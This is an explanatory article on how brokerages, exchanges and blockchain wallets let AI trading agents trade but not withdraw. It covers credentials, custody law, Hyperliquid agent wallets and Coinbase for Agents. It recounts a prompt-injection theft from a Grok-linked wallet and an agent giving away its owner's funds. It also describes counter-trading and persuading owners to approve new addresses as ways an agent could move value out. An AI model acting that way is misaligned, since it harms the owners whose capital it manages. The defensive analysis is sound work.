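# Trading accounts for AI agents that can trade but cannot withdraw to unapproved addresses

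## Agents, accounts and the ways money can be lost

Some brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchain wallets let customers have an AI system decide what to buy and sell in their accounts. Customers can often let the AI trade but block it from sending money out of the account, or let it send money only to addresses they approved in advance. They use these limits to keep access to their capital even if the AI makes a mistake or an attacker gains influence over it. How well the limits work depends on how the account can lose money, which in turn depends on how software gets access to it.

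### What an agent is

An agent here is an AI system that acts on an account through software tools, without a person performing each step. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on text that can turn plain-English instructions into the commands a trading system expects. Older trading bots follow fixed rules, such as selling when a price falls below a set level, whereas an agent can work out the orders for a request like "rebalance my portfolio". The owner is the person or firm whose capital is in the account, and the venue is the exchange, brokerage or on-chain market that executes the orders.

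*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent-run commerce, distinguishes four levels of agent autonomy. At the lowest level, the AI only gives advice. At the second, it carries out types of transaction that a person approved beforehand, and a person decides the exceptions. At the third, it trades freely within set policies, and a person reviews the results periodically. At the highest, a person sets only goals and constraints. A single product can span several levels. Robinhood, a US brokerage, advertises in *Put institutional power to work* that owners review each trade by default, but an owner can also tell an agent to trade without asking.

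In late September 2026, Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that over 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. If those accounts made all of these transactions, each averaged under 200 a day, which is more than most owners would want to check by hand.

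### Three ways into an account

An agent needs a credential, which is data that proves to the venue or the network that the agent may act. Three kinds matter here, and they differ greatly in what they allow a holder to do.

An API key is a string of characters that a venue issues so that a program can use an account on the owner's behalf. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program can send to another.) The agent's software attaches the key, or a code computed from it, to every request. The venue checks which rights the owner gave the key and refuses any request that falls outside them. The owner can cancel the key without changing the account's balance.

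A login grant does a similar job but requires less copying of secrets. Many agents now connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. Dissanayaka (2026) describes the login process in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*. The agent's first request carries no credential, so the service refuses it and directs the agent to the server that handles permissions. The owner logs in there and consents. That server then issues a token, a short-lived credential that specifies what the agent may do and which service should accept it, and the agent attaches the token to each later request. If the agent attempts something outside the grant, the service refuses and the agent has to ask for a wider one. Dissanayaka describes the token as the owner's authority on loan. She also warns that the owner consents only once, while the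 agent may act on that consent hundreds of requests later in ways the owner never pictured.

An agent's permission to read and its permission to trade can cover different accounts. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, positions and order history, but can trade only in one dedicated account.

The third kind of credential is a private key, which lets an agent move assets without going through a company. A blockchain is a ledger of who holds what, and many computers keep identical copies of it. An ordinary account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has a pair of linked keys. The public key yields the account's address, which anyone may know. The private key is secret and produces the signatures that authorise transactions. The network checks that the signature fits the address and that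 the balance covers the payment, but not who signed or why. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, therefore describes such an account as "controlled by anyone with the private keys".

A private key gives its holder total control of the assets at its address. It has no "trade only" setting, no daily limit, and no issuer who could cancel it. A copy works as well as the original, so an owner who suspects that somebody else has one can only try to move the assets to a new address before the other person does. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts API keys, which carry limited permissions that can be revoked, with private keys, which are bearer assets like banknotes and can be used by whoever has them. Some agents hold private keys anyway. Mao and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, in which the language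 model may control the keys directly. Ethereum also offers accounts that run on program code instead of a key and can apply their own rules, but an ordinary address cannot.

### Orders, transfers and withdrawals

An order is an instruction to exchange one asset for another at the venue. If an account holds $10,000 in cash and the agent buys $200 of Ford stock at a fair price, the account then holds $9,800 in cash and $200 of stock, so its total value is unchanged apart from fees. But if the agent pays $200 for something worth $120, the account loses $80 to the seller without any withdrawal.

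A transfer between an owner's accounts moves assets without changing what they are or who owns them. Robinhood customers make such a transfer when they fund the separate account their agent trades from. Owners use these transfers mostly to set how much money an agent has access to. An agent confined to an account holding $1,000 can lose at most $1,000, as long as the account cannot borrow.

A withdrawal sends assets from the venue to an outside bank account or blockchain address. That destination may belong to the owner or to a stranger, and the venue often cannot tell which.

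A brokerage or centralised exchange keeps the customer's balance in its own records and handles orders and withdrawals as separate requests, so it can allow one and refuse the other. An ordinary blockchain address does not separate them. The same private key signs every transaction, whether it is a purchase, a transfer to the owner's second address or a payment to a thief.

Mistakes on a blockchain are also harder to undo. A bank or card company keeps its own ledger and can correct an entry after a complaint. On a blockchain, the computers gather transactions into blocks, and each block contains a short fingerprint computed from the block before it. Altering an old payment would change its block's fingerprint, which would no longer match the one in the next block, so the other computers would reject the altered version, and nobody has the job of granting exceptions. The US Federal Trade Commission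 (FTC) tells consumers that cryptocurrency payments typically are not reversible and that they usually get their money back only if the recipient returns it. Recipients occasionally do so, out of goodwill or under outside pressure.

### Four sources of loss

Four sources of loss matter when deciding what an agent should be able to do: the agent makes a mistake, somebody plants instructions in what it reads, somebody steals its credential, or the agent pursues goals its owner did not set. Any trading account can also lose money when a reasonable purchase falls in price, but no permission setting prevents that, and it is not the concern here.

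Lobstar Wilde, an agent that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built on OpenClaw in February 2026, made the best-known mistake so far. Pash gave it a wallet with $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency token in its name and gave the agent five percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which Pash wrote as pashpashpash, reconstructs what followed. A software error made the agent's running conversation unreadable, so Pash had to start a new one. The agent reread its old logs and recovered its habits, including sending small gifts to people who begged from it online, but not the knowledge that its wallet already held 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token and checked its balance only afterward. It mistook the entire balance for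 what it had just bought and sent all of it.

Estimates of the loss vary. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives the agent's own figure of about a quarter of a million dollars. Pash put it at roughly $450,000, and an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), puts it at $441,000. The token was only days old and its price was swinging within the hour, so none of these figures is very reliable. The cause is clearer. The OECD entry attributes the loss to a misreading of the stranger's request, but Pash, who had the logs, at first suspected an attack, found none, and traced the error to the missing balance. This bookkeeping error led to the loss because the agent had the power to send its whole balance to a stranger. If it had been allowed only to trade, it could still have bought the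 $300 of tokens, but it could not have given anything away.

Owners will probably bear the loss from an error of this sort themselves. Finder compared the disclosures of five US platforms that introduced trading agents in 2026 and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The insurance that protects US brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a brokerage fails, but it does not cover trades the customer never intended.

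In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. This works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the web pages, posts and emails it consults as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are commands. A trading agent reads a lot of such material because following news and market commentary is part of its job.

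On May 4, 2026, an attacker used this weakness to empty much of a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on plain-language commands. Bankr automatically opens a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet, according to a statement from Bankr's team quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker sent Grok a disguised message on X. Grok decoded it and posted the result, which read as a payment command, and Bankr's agent carried it out, sending the attacker 3 billion tokens of a currency called DRB. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* values them at about $200,000, and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* at between $155,000 and $200,000. Bankr's developer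 later said that 80 percent had been returned.

Grok solved a puzzle in a public reply, and Bankr's agent accepted that reply as an order to pay, so the money was lost without anyone stealing a private key. Bankr had known of the danger. An earlier version of its agent ignored Grok's replies, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. CryptoSlate also reported that the attacker had first expanded what the wallet could do, so the rules had changed by the time of the theft. The same article warns that planted text could lead an agent that holds trading keys to place bad orders. It reports no case of that, but the mechanism would be the same.

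A thief who copies the agent's credential from a badly protected computer, or through a malicious add-on to the agent's software, can send requests without going through the agent, so careful behaviour by the language model offers no protection. The damage depends on the type of credential. A private key gives the thief full control of the address. An API key gives whatever rights the owner attached to it, until the owner cancels it. An MCP token should expire soon and work only with the service it names.

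An agent that pursues goals its owner did not set is a different problem from one that makes mistakes, because it may carry out its plan competently, and better arithmetic would not help. Robinhood's disclosures warn that agents "may behave in unexpected ways", which could include this. Lobstar Wilde again gives a mild example. Pash wrote that the agent developed a habit of giving money away after it read a book by Georges Bataille on the squandering of wealth. Accounts differ on whether this went against its owner's wishes. Pash recalled telling the agent to be itself and have fun, while the news site ForkLog reported that Pash had given it the task of turning $50,000 into $1 million. If ForkLog is right, every gift went against the agent's assignment, even when the agent sent the amount it intended.

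Each of these sources can do harm through orders alone, and each can do more, and faster, if the agent's credential also allows withdrawals.

| Source of loss | With the power to trade | With the power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's mistake | It buys the wrong asset or the wrong amount, or pays a bad price | It sends the wrong sum or picks the wrong recipient, as Lobstar Wilde did |
| Prompt injection | Planted text steers it into orders that suit the attacker | Planted text makes it pay the attacker directly, as with the Grok-linked wallet |
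| Theft of the credential | The thief places ruinous orders, or trades against the account for profit | The thief sends the balance to an address of their own |
| Ends the owner did not set | It takes positions that serve some purpose other than the owner's | It spends assets, gives them away or moves them beyond the owner's reach |

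## What "non-custodial" means, and the argument for separating the two powers

Companies often describe a trading agent as "non-custodial" to assure customers that it cannot steal their money, but people use "custody" in more than one way. In ordinary finance, a custodian is the firm that keeps the assets, such as a bank or a brokerage. For assessing what an agent could do, it is more useful to define custody as the power to move assets out of the owner's control, regardless of who holds legal title. By this definition, a thief who copies a private key has custody of the assets the key controls, even though the thief doesn't own them. A customer whose exchange has frozen withdrawals still owns a balance but does not have custody of it.

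Several parties can have custody of the same assets. If a customer keeps bitcoin on an exchange and can withdraw it, both the customer and the exchange have the power to send it elsewhere. To judge whether an agent has custody, an owner therefore needs to know whether the agent could send the assets away on its own.

### Two meanings of "non-custodial"

Cryptocurrency users usually call a wallet non-custodial if its owner, rather than a company, holds the keys. Their main worry is that an exchange holding customers' assets can go bankrupt, freeze accounts or lose the assets to hackers. People who sell trading agents often use the word to mean that the agent's operator (the person or firm that runs it) can trade in the account but cannot withdraw, even if an exchange holds the assets. Here, "non-custodial" has this second meaning, so the agent or its operator can act on the account but cannot,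 alone, send its assets to a destination that the owner has not approved.

The same arrangement can be custodial in one sense and non-custodial in the other. For example, an owner might keep money on an exchange and give an agent a trade-only API key, which can place, change and cancel orders but cannot withdraw. A cryptocurrency user would call the account custodial because the exchange holds the assets. The agent is still non-custodial because the exchange will refuse any withdrawal the agent requests. The key's settings do not protect the owner if the exchange fails.

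A smart account is a blockchain wallet run by a program that checks each transaction against rules before executing it. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a limited one, which the program accepts only for certain kinds of trade. Such an account can be non-custodial in both senses, because no company holds the assets and the agent cannot send them away. This holds only if the program has no flaws and nobody but the owner has the right to change it.

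The label "non-custodial" is most misleading when an agent holds the only private key to an ordinary blockchain address. A seller might use the label because no company holds the key, but the owner does not hold it either, and the agent can send the whole balance anywhere. Whoever controls the computer running the agent can usually copy the key and do the same. If the computer is designed so that even its operator cannot read the key, the agent alone has custody, and the owner has to rely on it to return the money.

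| Arrangement | Does the owner hold the keys, with no company in between? | Is the agent unable, alone, to send assets to an unapproved destination? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-only key at an exchange | No, the exchange holds the assets | Yes |
| Smart account with a restricted agent | Yes | Yes, if the program works as intended |
| Agent with the only private key | No, the agent holds the key | No |

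### How US law draws the line

Long before AI agents, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to decide whether an investment adviser's power to trade for a client is also the power to take the client's assets. Many clients give an adviser discretionary authority, which lets the adviser buy and sell without asking each time. The SEC's custody rule, 206(4)-2, requires advisers who could take a client's assets to keep them with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or brokerage, and submit to outside checks. The rule covers only advisers who are registered with the SEC or should be, so it does not apply to a customer who connects an agent to their own account. Its reasoning is still useful because agents raise a similar question.

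When the SEC's custody rule first appeared in 1962, custody meant physical possession, according to *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (SEC, 2023). Stock certificates were paper, and an adviser could keep them at the office. The SEC (2003) widened the definition to include "any authority to obtain possession" of a client's funds or securities. Since then, an adviser who can sign cheques for a client or withdraw from the client's account has had custody, even without using that power.

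The SEC deliberately left trading out of its definition of custody. Its draft had referred to "possession or control" of client assets, and some commenters objected that "control" might include advisers who merely trade. The SEC removed the word and explained in a footnote why instructing a custodian to make or settle trades is not custody. Custodians generally work on a "delivery versus payment" basis, releasing a client's cash only when the securities arrive and releasing securities only when the cash arrives. An adviser can therefore swap one asset for another but has little opportunity to take either. This protection comes from how the custodian settles trades, so it does not depend on the adviser's honesty. However, delivery versus payment does not ensure that what the client receives is worth what they paid.

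The SEC counted an adviser who deducts fees directly from a client's account as having custody, even though the industry asked for an exemption. It worried that advisers might take more than they were owed, and that clients would need account statements to notice. By the same reasoning, a company whose trading agent collects its fee from a client's account has some custody of that account, even if the agent can make no other withdrawals.

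Separating trading from custody was already normal in the industry by then. The SEC estimated from advisers' filings that 867 registered advisers, about 11 percent, had custody. The true share was higher, because many advisers who deducted fees had reported that they did not have custody.

In 2017, the SEC's staff concluded that an adviser has custody of a client's assets if the client has signed a standing instruction letting the adviser send money to a particular third party, such as a landlord or a relative. *The SEC provides new custody rule* (2017), an article from the law firm Chapman and Cutler, explains that an adviser with custody must have an independent accountant make a surprise examination of the client's assets. But the staff's no-action letter, which states when the staff will not recommend enforcement, says advisers with these standing instructions may skip the examination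 if they meet seven conditions. The client must name the recipient in a signed instruction to the custodian and must be able to cancel it. The custodian must verify the instruction and notify the client after each transfer. The adviser must have no power to change the recipient or where the money goes, and must keep records showing that the recipient is not a related party.

These conditions describe an address allowlist, a list of the only destinations to which transfers are permitted. The staff treated it as a safeguard that makes custody less dangerous but does not remove it. An agent that can pay only the owner's landlord is non-custodial in the sense used here, but an adviser with the same power would have custody under US law. The difference matters to any firm that relies on the word "non-custodial" in a legal document.

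In 2023, the SEC proposed to treat discretionary trading as custody. Under the proposal, an adviser would have custody if it could change an asset's beneficial owner, the person entitled to benefit from it, as selling a client's stock does. The SEC gave an example of how an adviser could use trading authority to steal. For some investments, such as shares in a large loan, an administrator keeps the ownership records instead of the client's custodian. An adviser could tell the administrator to sell the client's share and pay the proceeds into the adviser's own account without the client or the custodian knowing.

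Permission to trade is safe in this respect only if the proceeds must return to the client's account. Many blockchain trading programs have the same weakness, because they let whoever submits a trade choose the address that receives the proceeds.

The proposal would still have exempted advisers from the surprise examination if their only power was to have a qualified custodian make delivery-versus-payment trades. The SEC thought these trades carried less risk, but no longer thought they fell outside custody altogether.

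The proposal never took effect. *Custody rule or perhaps the safeguarding rule is back*, from the US law firm Bressler, describes "a roar of opposition from the industry", mostly over the proposal's breadth. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and later put custody back on its agenda. By contrast, the new rules it proposed on October 1, 2026 are meant to let advisers trade at their discretion without triggering onerous custody requirements, according to *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026). The public has 60 days to comment after the new rules appear in the Federal Register.

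The same package would let advisers use "self-custody" for crypto assets in limited circumstances, which adds to the confusion over terms. Cryptocurrency users say "self-custody" when they hold their own keys. For a client who wants to keep assets out of an adviser's hands, the term means nearly the opposite in this proposal, because the adviser holds the client's assets. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce clarified this meaning, as the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net reported in *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026).

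### The argument in four premises

The case for giving an agent the power to trade but not to withdraw rests on four premises:

1. Capital leaves the owner only by a transfer to an outside destination.
2. Trading changes what the account holds, not who owns it.
3. The venue or blockchain enforces the ban on withdrawals where the agent cannot reach it.
4. The agent cannot change the ban.

If all four are true, the capital stays under the owner's control however the agent behaves. The argument is attractive because it does not require a trustworthy agent. The venue would refuse a withdrawal to an unapproved address whether the request came from a confused agent, an agent following an attacker's planted text, an agent with aims of its own, or a thief using the agent's key. The owner only has to know what the venue will accept and does not have to predict what a language model will do, which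 is hard.

An address allowlist weakens the ban on withdrawals slightly by letting the agent make transfers, but only to places the owner chose, such as the owner's bank account. The argument for separating the two powers holds equally well as long as the agent cannot add to the list and nobody else controls an address on it.

Of the four premises, the claim about where enforcement happens has the strongest general support. If an owner only instructs the agent never to withdraw, the language model might not follow the instruction, and a thief with the key would never see it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers mostly look for safety within the model, which will prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and calls for defences in the surrounding system.

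They also point out that no such defence can show that a program captures what its user wanted, even if it proves that the program ran exactly as written. A venue can enforce a ban on withdrawals perfectly and still leave the owner exposed if the owner needed a different rule.

Investment advisers and the SEC's staff had a similar dispute in 2017. Some advisers had promised their clients that they would only trade, but the clients' separate agreements with their custodians allowed the advisers to make withdrawals. The staff considered these advisers to have custody because the custodians would have obeyed their withdrawal instructions. The Investment Adviser Association (IAA), the industry's trade group, objected in a joint letter that advisers are not "authorized or permitted" to do what their contracts with clients forbid.

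The IAA's argument is somewhat persuasive for a firm that clients can sue and regulators can punish, but much less so for software. An agent whose instructions forbid withdrawals but whose key allows them is in the same position as those advisers, except that it has no licence that a regulator could revoke. The staff's test is better for agents because it considers what the custodian would do if it received a withdrawal request.

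The premise that the agent cannot change the ban also has a parallel in the custody rules. In 2023, the SEC asked whether to exempt an adviser that could send a client's money only to the client's own mailing address on file, and whether the exemption should require that the adviser be unable to change that address. Brokerages already have to send notice of a new address to the old one, so that customers learn of changes they did not make. An allowlist needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit the list can add any address and then send money to it.

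### Permission and authority

A distinction from computer security research on object-capability systems shows that the two premises about transfers and trading are weaker than they seem. In these systems, a program can use a file, an account or another program only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies the thing and grants the right to use it. Because programs can ask one another for help, a designer who knows what each program may use directly does not yet know what each could cause to happen.

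*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permission, which is what it may do directly, from its authority, which is everything it can bring about, including through others. For example, an office assistant may have no key to the safe but a manager who opens it whenever the assistant asks. The assistant has no permission to open the safe but has the authority to get it opened.

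*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example. A company let customers use its compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory to record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers had no permission to write to the billing file, but they could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records even though every permission check worked correctly.

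The theft from the Grok-linked wallet worked in much the same way. The attacker had no permission to pay from the wallet, but had the authority to cause a payment through Grok and Bankr's agent.

A trade-only key lets an agent place orders, and every filled order transfers some of the owner's assets to an outside party in exchange for something else. The agent chooses which assets to trade, when, and often at what price.

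If the outsider is an accomplice, the agent can trade at prices that favour the accomplice, a technique called counter-trading. The accomplice can then withdraw the gains from their own account, where no ban applies. The agent can therefore move money out through trades without having permission to withdraw it.

This casts doubt on the premise that capital leaves only by a transfer to an outside destination. Assets can leave with nothing in return only by such a transfer, but value can also leave through a trade that returns too little. The premise that trading does not change who owns the account's contents has the same gap, because the owner still owns whatever is left, but it may be worth much less. A more defensible version of both premises is that nothing leaves the account unless something else comes in. Delivery versus payment guarantees this, but it protects the owner only as far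 as the price is fair.

Authority is also harder to check than permission. An owner can read an agent's permissions on a settings page, but its authority depends on the market and on how other people and programs respond to the agent. Two agents with identical keys can have very different authority, depending on what they can buy. An agent that can buy only shares in large companies will struggle to give money away, because thousands of other traders keep the price close to what everyone else is paying. But if an agent can buy any token, an accomplice could create one, hold nearly all of it and set the price. An agent may also have authority through its owner, since it could ask the owner to approve a new withdrawal address and give a plausible reason.

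In the custody rule, "authority to obtain possession" means a formal right to instruct the custodian, which is closer to what Miller and Shapiro call permission than to what they call authority. An earlier definition of custody, which the SEC added in 1985 to the form that advisers use to register, also covered advisers with "the ability to appropriate" client assets, according to Mondaq's *Regulation of custodial practices under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940*. The 2003 text of the rule does not include that phrase. An adviser who drained an account by counter-trading would be committing fraud, but under the 2003 rule the power to place those trades would not have counted as custody.

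### The case for letting agents pay

Some researchers think that banning agents from making payments removes much of their usefulness. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes markets in which agents buy services from one another. A research agent might buy another dataset it needs, or a trading agent might pay one service for market data and another to find the best way to execute an order. These purchases can be small, frequent and hard to predict, so requiring a person to approve each one would remove most of the benefit. An agent that can only trade can use only the services its owner subscribed to in advance.

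A strict ban is also awkward on a blockchain. Every Ethereum transaction costs a fee, so even an agent that only trades needs a balance from which someone can pay the fee.

The central idea of Gong's chapter is "bounded autonomy", not unlimited spending. Gong argues that these systems are valuable because they widen the set of actions that owners can safely delegate, and that each agent should act within a mandate and leave records that others can check. Gong also notes that a mistaken trading signal does not by itself move assets, whereas a payment immediately changes who has a right to what. An order falls between the two, since it sends some assets out but brings others back.

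An agent that buys data needs some money to spend, but that is a weak reason to let it withdraw from the account that holds the owner's savings. The owner could put $50 in a separate wallet for purchases and keep $50,000 in an account that allows only trades. If someone tricked the agent into paying a fake data provider, the direct loss would be at most $50. A separate wallet works less well when payments are large or are the agent's main job, as with an agent that manages a company's cash and pays its suppliers. In those cases, the owner needs an allowlist and spending limits, and has to accept some custody risk.

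### The case for approving every order

Other critics think trade-only access allows too much. They argue that if an agent can lose most of an account through orders alone, the owner should approve every order as well as every withdrawal.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, has raised concerns that support this view. According to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026), FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond what their users intended, and that an agent's reasoning may be hard to reconstruct when it took many steps. It also warned that general-purpose agents may lack the financial knowledge for complex tasks, and that many similar agents could reach the same conclusion at once and move the market together.

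A ban on withdrawals addresses none of these problems. An agent told to "reduce your exposure" if markets become volatile has to decide what counts as volatile and what to sell, and it can misjudge both without exceeding its permissions.

Requiring the owner to approve each order would catch some of these errors, particularly an order for the wrong asset or for ten times the intended amount. But an owner who sees no other quote is unlikely to notice a slightly bad price. At the pace of Robinhood's agents, an owner who spent 30 seconds on each transaction might also need over an hour and a half a day. Most people would start to approve orders without reading them, and the agent could then in effect trade freely, whatever its permissions. Prices also move while an order waits, so the delay can cost the owner money even when they pay attention.

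Approval is more practical when the owner reserves it for unusual orders. The News International describes a pattern that is becoming standard, in which trading platforms cap the size of orders, block withdrawals, exclude trades with borrowed money and ask for approval before an agent sells long-term holdings. An owner might then see two or three requests a week and have time to think about each.

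The approval step protects against theft only if the venue enforces it. If the agent's own software asks the owner for confirmation and then sends the order with an ordinary key, a thief who copies the key can send orders without the owner's confirmation.

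## Trade-only access on exchanges and brokerages

Exchanges and brokerages enforce the ban on withdrawals on their own servers. They differ in how they check requests and in how much an agent can do without withdrawing.

### How a venue tells an order from a withdrawal

An order specifies an asset, an amount and whether to buy or sell, while a withdrawal specifies an amount and a destination.

Suppose an owner has $10,000 at an exchange and gives an agent a trade-only key. The agent decides to buy $200 of ether, the currency of Ethereum. The order goes through in five steps:

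1. The agent's software writes a request to buy $200 of ether at the best available price, and attaches the key.
2. The exchange's server confirms that the key is genuine and still valid, and finds the account it belongs to.
3. The server checks that the key carries the right to trade, and that the order fits any limits the owner has set.
4. The server checks that the account holds $200, then passes the order to the system that matches buyers with sellers.
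5. The exchange deducts $200 from the account, adds the ether to the same account and reports the result to the agent.

Suppose that text planted in a news article persuades the agent to send the remaining $9,800 to a stranger. The agent's software sends a withdrawal request with the same key. The server confirms that the key is genuine, but the key lacks the right to withdraw, so the server returns an error at the third step. It would return the same error whatever the balance or destination, even if the money were going to the owner's own bank account.

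An order is also safe in that it has no field for a recipient. Hyperliquid's *Exchange endpoint*, the official list of requests that one large exchange accepts, shows that an order specifies the asset, side, price, size and type. The proceeds go to the account that placed it. An agent therefore cannot sell the owner's assets and direct the payment elsewhere, as an adviser could in the SEC's example of the shared loan.

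Some venues have a setting that lets agents withdraw, which an owner can switch on by mistake or because an agent gave a plausible reason. Others don't offer agents withdrawals at all, which is safer because it doesn't depend on the owner choosing the right settings. For example, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, has no withdrawal permission for agents that connect through its MCP server.

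### Hyperliquid's agent wallets

Hyperliquid runs on its own blockchain and mainly offers perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. It uses signatures to separate the power to trade from the power to withdraw. Each account has a private key with full control over it, so an owner who wants an agent only to trade needs a second key with fewer powers.

Hyperliquid calls the owner's main account the master account and the second key an agent wallet, or API wallet. The owner generates this key, then approves it by signing a message with the master account's key. Despite its name, an agent wallet holds no money. It only signs, and the funds stay in the master account. Chainstack's *Hyperliquid agent wallets and nonce state machine* (2026), a technical guide from a company that runs blockchain servers, notes that looking up an agent wallet's balance usually returns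 an empty account.

| Action | Who can sign it |
|---|---|
| Place, change or cancel an order | Agent wallet or master account |
| Change leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) | Agent wallet or master account |
| Move money between parts of the same account | Agent wallet or master account |
| Send money to another user | Master account only |
| Withdraw from Hyperliquid | Master account only |
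| Approve another agent wallet | Master account only |

Chainstack's developer documentation describes most of this division. It states that agents can place orders, cancel them and change leverage, but cannot transfer funds, withdraw or approve other agents.

Hyperliquid's own documentation supports the division less directly. Orders and cancellations use a compact signature format that agent wallets can produce. Withdrawals, payments to other users and approvals of new agents use a longer format that requires the master account's signature. For payments, Hyperliquid describes this format as human-readable, which lets wallet software show owners what they are about to sign. The documentation also describes one special transfer that "can be signed by an agent", which implies that an agent cannot sign ordinary transfers.

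To place an order, an agent's software encodes it as an exact sequence of bytes. The software adds a number it will never use again and, where relevant, an expiry time and the address of the account to trade for. It computes a short fingerprint of the whole sequence, and the agent wallet signs the fingerprint.

Hyperliquid rebuilds the same bytes from the request and uses the signature to calculate which address signed them. It then looks up which master account approved that address and checks that the agent may trade for the account named in the order. If everything matches, it executes the order with the owner's funds.

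If a signed order is changed in any way, Hyperliquid calculates the wrong signer and rejects the order with an error that no such user or API wallet exists. Chainstack gives the example of writing an order's size as 0.0010 instead of 0.001, which changes the bytes, and therefore the fingerprint, even though the sizes are equal. Somebody who intercepts a signed order therefore cannot enlarge it or redirect it to another account. They also cannot submit it twice, because Hyperliquid rejects a one-time number it has already seen from that signer.

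A withdrawal request on Hyperliquid specifies an amount and a destination, but has no listed field for the account the money comes from. The signature seems to determine the account. If so, a withdrawal signed by an agent wallet would draw on the agent wallet's own address, which is empty. When the master account signs, the computers that run the blockchain approve the withdrawal, and the money arrives about five minutes later, less a $1 fee.

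An agent on Hyperliquid can sign a special transfer that moves money between parts of an account, such as its ordinary balance and the balance that backs its futures. Hyperliquid requires the destination address to match the source, so the money stays with the owner. Chainstack's statement that agents cannot transfer funds is therefore slightly too broad.

Neither Hyperliquid's nor Chainstack's documentation makes clear whether an agent can deposit into a Hyperliquid vault, which is a pool of money that one trader manages for all the depositors. Chainstack lists vault deposits among the actions that use the compact format, which is the format agents sign. If Hyperliquid accepts these deposits from agents, an agent could put the owner's money under a stranger's management. The owner would still have a claim on the deposit, but the stranger could lose the money by trading.

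An order on Hyperliquid can also pay an outsider directly, because it may include a fee for a "builder", typically the developer whose software submitted the order. The owner must first approve each builder and a maximum fee, so an agent cannot use the fee to pay an accomplice the owner has not approved. This approval uses the longer format, as a withdrawal does.

The main weakness of agent wallets is that the owner's approval is broad. The approval message contains the agent's address, an optional name and an optional expiry date. It has no fields for maximum order size, permitted markets or maximum leverage. An approved agent can therefore trade the whole balance in any market and raise its own leverage.

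Chainstack recommends that owners add the missing limits with their own software. In its design, the language model never holds the key and can only propose a trade. An ordinary program with fixed rules checks the asset, size and price, and a separate signing service signs the orders that pass. This protects well against a mistaken or manipulated model, but not against a thief who copies the key from the signing service.

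### Coinbase for Agents

Coinbase, a large US exchange, enforces more of these limits on its own servers. Its product, Coinbase for Agents, lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency, US stocks and futures in a customer's account. When customers connect an agent, they choose what it can do and which portfolios (separate balances within one Coinbase account, much like sub-accounts) it can use. According to Coinbase's current documentation, its servers check these permissions on every request, and neither the agent nor the customer's prompts can change them.

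No tool in the product can withdraw cash or cryptocurrency. An agent can transfer money only between the customer's own portfolios, except to buy data.

This promise covers only the tools. Customers who run the product from a command line give it an API key, and a thief who copied the key could use it without Coinbase's tools. The key's own rights would then determine what the thief could do. Coinbase says that a key without the "Transfer" right cannot move funds between portfolios, but does not say on the same page whether a key with that right could send money out through another Coinbase service. Leaving the right off is therefore prudent unless the agent needs it.

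Customers can limit, in US dollars, the value of a single order and the combined value of all orders in the past 24 hours. Suppose the limits are $500 per order and $2,000 per 24 hours, and the agent places four $500 orders within an hour, starting at 9 on Monday morning. Coinbase will refuse any further order until just after 9 on Tuesday, when the first order is more than 24 hours old. A limit of zero pauses the agent's orders.

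Coinbase doesn't cap orders unless the customer sets limits, so the ban on withdrawals is the only default restriction. The limits are quite new. In its launch announcement, Coinbase promised only that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size, and Bulusu (2026), in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, reported the limits' introduction on November 12.

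The limits don't apply to everything an agent can do with the money. Coinbase exempts these actions:

- closing a position
- take-profit and stop-loss exits, which are instructions attached to an order that close the position if the price reaches a set level
- converting one asset into another with the separate conversion tool
- transfers between the customer's portfolios

Exempting trades that close a position makes sense, because a limit that stopped a customer from closing a falling position would do more harm than good. But the exemption also lets an agent that has used up its limit close a sound position at a very bad time.

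Coinbase values each order when the agent submits it, before fees. A market order, which accepts whatever price is available, can therefore cost more than the limit. The agent can avoid this on purchases by specifying how many dollars to spend instead of how much of the asset to buy. When a limit applies, Coinbase refuses any order it cannot value.

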